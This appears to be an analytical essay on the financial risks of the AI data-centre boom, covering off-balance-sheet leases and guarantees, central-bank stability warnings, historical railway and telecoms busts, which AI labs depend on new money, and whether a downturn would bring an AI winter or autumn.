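Losses can spread without anyone missing a payment. Schmedders, a finance professor, argues that if a large customer cut its spending plans, investors would mark down several projects that had looked unrelated. When the rating agency S&P changed its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for the vehicles that had borrowed to build two data centres for Meta, in Louisiana and Texas.

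### Three trillion dollars of promises

The Hyperion data centre in Louisiana shows how a company can use a building without carrying the debt for it. Meta owns 20% of the venture building it, and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital own 80%. A separate vehicle called Beignet borrowed about $27 billion, around 90% of the project's value, and Meta's rent will help repay it. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School estimates that the project will have $1.12 of cash for every $1 due on the debt. If that cash fell by more than about 11%, the venture could not pay in full.

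Meta's leases can run until 2049, but it can end them every four years. If it does, the owners sell the site, and Meta must pay the difference if the price is below an agreed floor. Meta does not count this promise, called a residual value guarantee, as debt because it may never have to pay anything. The arrangement is a form of off-balance-sheet financing, but the lenders still rely on Meta.

In its November review of financial stability, the Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion of leases that seven companies have signed but not yet started, and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and "take-or-pay" contracts, under which a customer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) names the seven as Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. The Fed expects their ordinary debt to pass $800 billion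 by the end of the year.

The $3 trillion is a maximum, and the Fed warns against comparing it directly with debt. Much of it falls due years from now. If it fell due evenly over 15 years, the companies would pay $200 billion a year, and at an interest rate of 6% those payments would be worth about $1.9 trillion today. Some of the guarantees will also expire unused.

The riskier slices of data-centre debt belong mostly to high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit vehicles. Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, rarely trades, so nobody sees a price fall until a fund manager marks a loan down or a borrower fails. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to the whole network, including loans to the technology giants and to electricity companies. That figure is the amount they have at stake, not a forecast of losses.

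Bond investors have already become choosier. Pimco, one of the world's largest bond managers, put about $18 billion into Meta's data-centre debt in 2025 and $10 billion into an Oracle project this April. By late October it had sold about half of each holding at a profit, Schmedders reports. Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans that mature between 2027 and 2029, and some companies have shelved planned bond sales, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*.

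### The warnings

In May 2026, economists at the European Central Bank (ECB) simulated a severe shock to private credit. They found "limited" direct losses at the euro area's financial institutions, but larger knock-on losses for insurers and pension funds as other assets also fell in value, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

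In August, ECB economists argued that share prices could fall sharply even if investors have judged AI correctly, according to Randall (2026) in *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?*. While only a few companies use a new technology, investors can limit the risk of its failure by spreading their money across other companies. Once the whole economy depends on it, nobody can avoid the risk, so investors demand a higher return. If they want 9% instead of 8%, a share whose dividends grow at 4% a year loses a fifth of its price, even though the technology has succeeded and the profit forecast hasn't changed.

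The same economists note that governments and central banks have less room to respond than they had after the dot-com crash. The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1% by mid-2003, but investors now expect it to raise rates.

By November the ECB's main worry was debt. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review, November 2026* (2026) compares the quick move to borrowing with both the dot-com boom and the American mortgage boom, but does not call AI a bubble, according to Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. It estimates the technology giants' off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion, more than the Fed's figure, and notes that much of the debt will outlast the chips it paid for. Investors now demand more interest from these companies than from others with the same credit rating, especially on long-term loans, perhaps because they think the ratings are too generous.

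Ruchir Sharma, the chairman of Rockefeller International, made a broader case in *Foreign Affairs* on 13 October. He accepts that AI is real and transformative, and thinks that is why the bubble is so large. He looks for four excesses (prices that are too high, too many people owning the shares, too much investment and too much debt) and finds all of them.

Sharma also thinks that the American government's deficit, more than 6% of national output, is hiding how weak profits are. He uses a formula that the economists Michał Kalecki and Jerome Levy worked out separately. If the government pays out $100 more than it collects in taxes, other people and companies must together take in $100 more than they pay out, and some of that becomes profit. By this formula, the deficit accounts for more than half of company profits. But the formula is an accounting identity, so it can't be used to predict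 what would happen if the deficit shrank. Profits could fall by less than the deficit if households saved less or companies invested more.

He expects the bond market to end the boom, because AI companies will not be able to afford their expansion if long-term interest rates rise. So far, AI shares have sunk even though long-term rates ended up slightly lower. But the extra interest that AI borrowers pay has risen, which could squeeze them without any general rise in rates.

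Sharma's account of who would suffer is harder to fault. The ten largest companies in the S&P 500 make up nearly 40% of its value, and all of them are heavily involved in AI. Chip makers make up an even larger share of the South Korean and Taiwanese stock indexes. The South Korean market's value rose from $1.5 trillion to more than $5 trillion in about 18 months. A cut in orders from a few American companies would therefore also hurt South Korea and Taiwan.

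Gary Gensler gave the most specific of these warnings, forecasting a recession before the November 2028 election. According to Tom's Guide's *The only question is if it’s a soft recession*, he told CNN that investment in railways, electricity and the internet had all reached a plateau and then shrunk. He could not say exactly when the downturn would come or how bad it would be. Twelve American recessions have begun since 1946, so one starts in roughly a quarter of all two-year periods. A recession starting in 2027 would be weak evidence for his explanation on its own, but much stronger evidence if cuts in data-centre spending came first.

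### Can the largest companies contain the damage?

Many analysts think the risk is limited. Gary Tan, a fund manager at Allspring Global Investments, says that strong balance sheets and cash flow at the companies paying for the AI expansion limit the risk in the short term. Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a strategist at the Dutch bank ING, sees no systemic risk in those companies' ties to one another (both are quoted in iG's *Qual o risco do investimento 'circular' entre empresas de IA* (2026)). Yardeni Research is also fairly calm, since the possible triggers of a bear market scored low on its October meter.

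The companies' accounts partly support them. Operations at the four largest builders and Oracle bring in about $720 billion of cash a year. If the seven companies in the Fed's count had to pay $200 billion a year for their promises, that would take less than 30% of this cash, which doesn't include what Nvidia and Broadcom earn. Oracle is weaker than the others, and by July a rating agency had cut its credit rating to the lowest investment grade.

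The giants can protect themselves by spending less. If Microsoft or Meta cancelled next year's chip orders, its free cash flow would jump and its bondholders would be safer, but Nvidia, the builders and the neoclouds would lose the sales. The giants' strong balance sheets therefore protect against their own default but do little for companies further down the chain. Take-or-pay contracts slow cuts like these, because a customer that must pay anyway saves nothing by leaving. So the $3 trillion of promises burdens the giants but protects the companies owed the money. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that the Fed saw both effects. The largest firms could absorb losses that would otherwise spread, but their exposure could be "substantially larger" than their balance sheets suggest.

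By a rough calculation, a fall in AI investment might directly cost the American economy about 0.8% of national output. If the four biggest builders cut their spending by 30%, or about $220 billion, and half of that would have gone on imports, American output would fall by $110 billion. Companies that supply the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November. If Americans owned all those shares and spent 3 cents less for each dollar they lost, a common rule of thumb, they would cut their spending by another $126 billion. Together, the two cuts would cause a serious slowdown, but an economy growing at 2% or more could take them without shrinking.

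A fall in AI investment would do much more damage only if it involved a lot of borrowed money. The Nasdaq fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, yet the 2001 recession was mild, because most of the losses fell on people who had not borrowed to buy their shares. In 2008 the losses fell on banks that had borrowed heavily to hold mortgages. Barr said he was "less concerned about direct losses" from AI, because the boom still relies on a limited amount of debt and the biggest banks have plenty of capital. He worried more about hedge funds that have borrowed to buy shares.

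Suppose such a fund holds $100 of shares, bought with $20 of its own money and $80 of borrowed money. If prices fall by 10%, its shares are worth $90 and its own stake has halved to $10. To get back to borrowing $4 for every $1 of its own, it has to sell $40 of shares. When other funds sell at the same time, prices fall further and all of them have to sell more.

In Europe, too, banks look sturdier than the funds. As of June, euro area banks had committed €24.3 billion to 165 large companies in the AI supply chain and their subsidiaries, according to UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area*. That is tiny beside the sums in America. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB considers the banks "well positioned" to absorb shocks but thinks some other financial firms have weaker safeguards.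 Overall, the evidence favours the view that shareholders would lose heavily, some neoclouds would fail and everyone else would suffer a tolerable blow. That judgement is weakest on private credit, because nobody outside the funds can see how much of it there is.

### What railways and fibre left behind

British investment in railways reached 6.7% of national income at its peak in the 1840s, according to The Indian Express. The $740 billion that the four biggest builders may spend in 2026 is about 2.4% of American output, and some of that money goes abroad. Railway investors lost heavily, partly because many had paid only a deposit on their shares and had to pay the rest while prices were falling. Companies that have signed leases on unfinished data centres have similarly committed to paying later. Despite the investors' losses, about 90% of the railway lines eventually became part of the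 British rail system.

The telecoms companies of the late 1990s are the closer precedent. They borrowed to lay far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and their suppliers lent them money to buy equipment. Lucent, a telephone equipment maker, had promised its customers about $8 billion of such loans by 2000. Its customer Winstar went bankrupt the next year, and Lucent's own sales collapsed as others stopped buying. According to 第一财经's *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026), the Fed thinks AI investment may soon outpace the telecoms boom, though strong cash flow meant the largest companies had less need to borrow, at least until this year.

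More than half of publicly listed dot-com companies had failed by 2004. The fibre-optic cable stayed in the ground, and the cheap bandwidth it provided lowered the price of internet services and helped companies such as Amazon to grow. This did not help the shareholders who had paid for the cable, and the Nasdaq did not regain its 2000 peak until 2015.

Old chips would be less useful after a bust than old track or cable. Old fibre can carry more data if someone fits better equipment at each end, but an old chip never gets faster. By Alphabet and Microsoft's reported split, only $25 to $40 of every $100 goes on buildings, power connections and other things that may last for decades, compared with the $90 that the railway figure suggests. The comparison is unfair to AI in one way, because railways also had to replace locomotives and telecoms companies had to replace switches.

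Even the long-lived part may go unused. Barr said that extra power capacity would be useful in some parts of the United States whatever happens to AI, but that in others it could sit idle for years, as fibre did in some areas after the 1990s. However, the AI boom has also produced trained models, which, unlike railways, cost almost nothing to copy. Anyone who has downloaded an open model, such as Qwen or DeepSeek, can keep using it even if its maker goes bankrupt.

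### Which laboratories need new money

Researchers would feel a bust very differently depending on who pays them.

| Laboratory | Where the money comes from | What would hurt most |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Meta's AI teams | The parent's advertising and other businesses | Shareholders who demand positive free cash flow |
| Anthropic | Customers, and more than $110 billion from its share sales in November | Falling prices or sales |
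| OpenAI | Customers and investors, including its suppliers | Investors who refuse the next round |
| Safe Superintelligence and similar start-ups | Investors | The same, with little or no revenue to fall back on |
| University groups | Mostly public grants, with some company money | Budget cuts, or companies ending partnerships |

Without new money, OpenAI's reserves would last about six years at its 2025 rate of loss, but only a year or so if it paid for all the computing it has promised to buy. Its survival would therefore depend on renegotiating those contracts. Circular financing spreads losses, but it also gives suppliers such as Microsoft and Nvidia good reason to agree, because they own part of OpenAI and would lose their stakes if they forced it into bankruptcy.

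Start-ups have less bargaining power. Sharma expects a bust to hit about 70,000 AI start-ups and leave a few survivors in a stronger position. Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI, also expects a correction and consolidation over the next few years. Many researchers at the failed companies would move to companies that could still pay them, so research would continue but in fewer places.

### Cheap second-hand compute

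Universities and small firms might gain from a glut of AI chips. A chip that has lost most of its value is worth running as long as it rents for more than its electricity costs. Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, draws up to 700 watts. Including its share of the server and cooling, it might need 1.4 kilowatts, which costs 14 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company that bought H100s for very little from a bankrupt neocloud could rent them out cheaply and still make money.

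If the rent for a chip fell from $2 an hour to 50 cents, a university group that needed 100 chips for a month would pay $36,000 instead of $144,000. Many grants could cover only the lower amount. But cheap chips would not let universities train the largest models. One estimate is that a training run of 10^27 operations needs 200,000 chips, which would still cost about $216 million to rent for three months at 50 cents an hour each.

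The benefit would also depend on who bought the chips. The most likely buyers are the companies with the most cash, because they already have the buildings, power and engineers to run them. A university that bought old servers would have to find all three. It could rent chips instead, but only if the new owners rented them out rather than keeping them for their own research.

### An autumn or a winter

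In *The end of the winters* (2025), Carlos Fenollosa, who blogs about science and computing, accepts that AI shares are overpriced but argues that AI winters are over and that the worst to expect is an "AI autumn". He thinks the earlier winters came because researchers made promises that failed and were left with mostly useless models. Today's models, he argues, would stay useful for decades even if they never improved by 1%. If funding ran out, he expects researchers would make smaller models do the same work and look for more efficient designs, which might even be a better use of their time.

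He is probably right that people would go on using the models. The biggest builders have bought so many chips recently that most of theirs will be less than two years old at the start of 2027. If they stopped buying tomorrow, there would still be plenty of machines to run existing models until about 2030. The expert systems of the 1980s, by contrast, needed constant upkeep.

But a useful product doesn't guarantee money for research, as the fate of the field after XCON showed. In telecoms, people used the internet more every year after 2001, yet Lucent cut back Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented, because it could no longer afford the lab. An AI company that survived by selling today's models cheaply might also cut research, since training the next model is its largest optional cost.

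Gary Marcus, by contrast, told the Financial Times that the boom rests on unsustainable economics and technological dead ends, according to Tom's Guide. If he is right about the technology, Fenollosa's autumn could be much more severe, because research funders would have no reason to return after the bust, even if engineers kept making existing methods cheaper. The 2026 results in mathematics make a general dead end hard to believe, but one limited to work that computers can't check is more plausible. That would be enough to ruin many investors, but governments and drug companies would still have good reasons to pay for work that computers can check.

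If the whole industry halved its investment, that would meet Grunewald's test for an AI winter. But the four biggest builders would still be spending $370 billion a year, only a little less than in 2025. Researchers would have far more compute than they had when GPT-4 came out, so few of them would call it a winter.

A real AI winter would require several kinds of funder to stop investing at once and stay away. In the 1970s a handful of officials could bring that about. Today Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which have other profits, would have to stop, along with the Chinese government and the investors who backed the start-ups. A financial crash could quickly drive out the start-up investors. The others would probably leave only if new models stopped being worth what they cost to train, or if laws stopped companies from training them. Opposition to data centres is growing in the United States,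 and some politicians want a moratorium on building more. A ban would be an unusual cause of a winter because it could come while the technology was working well.
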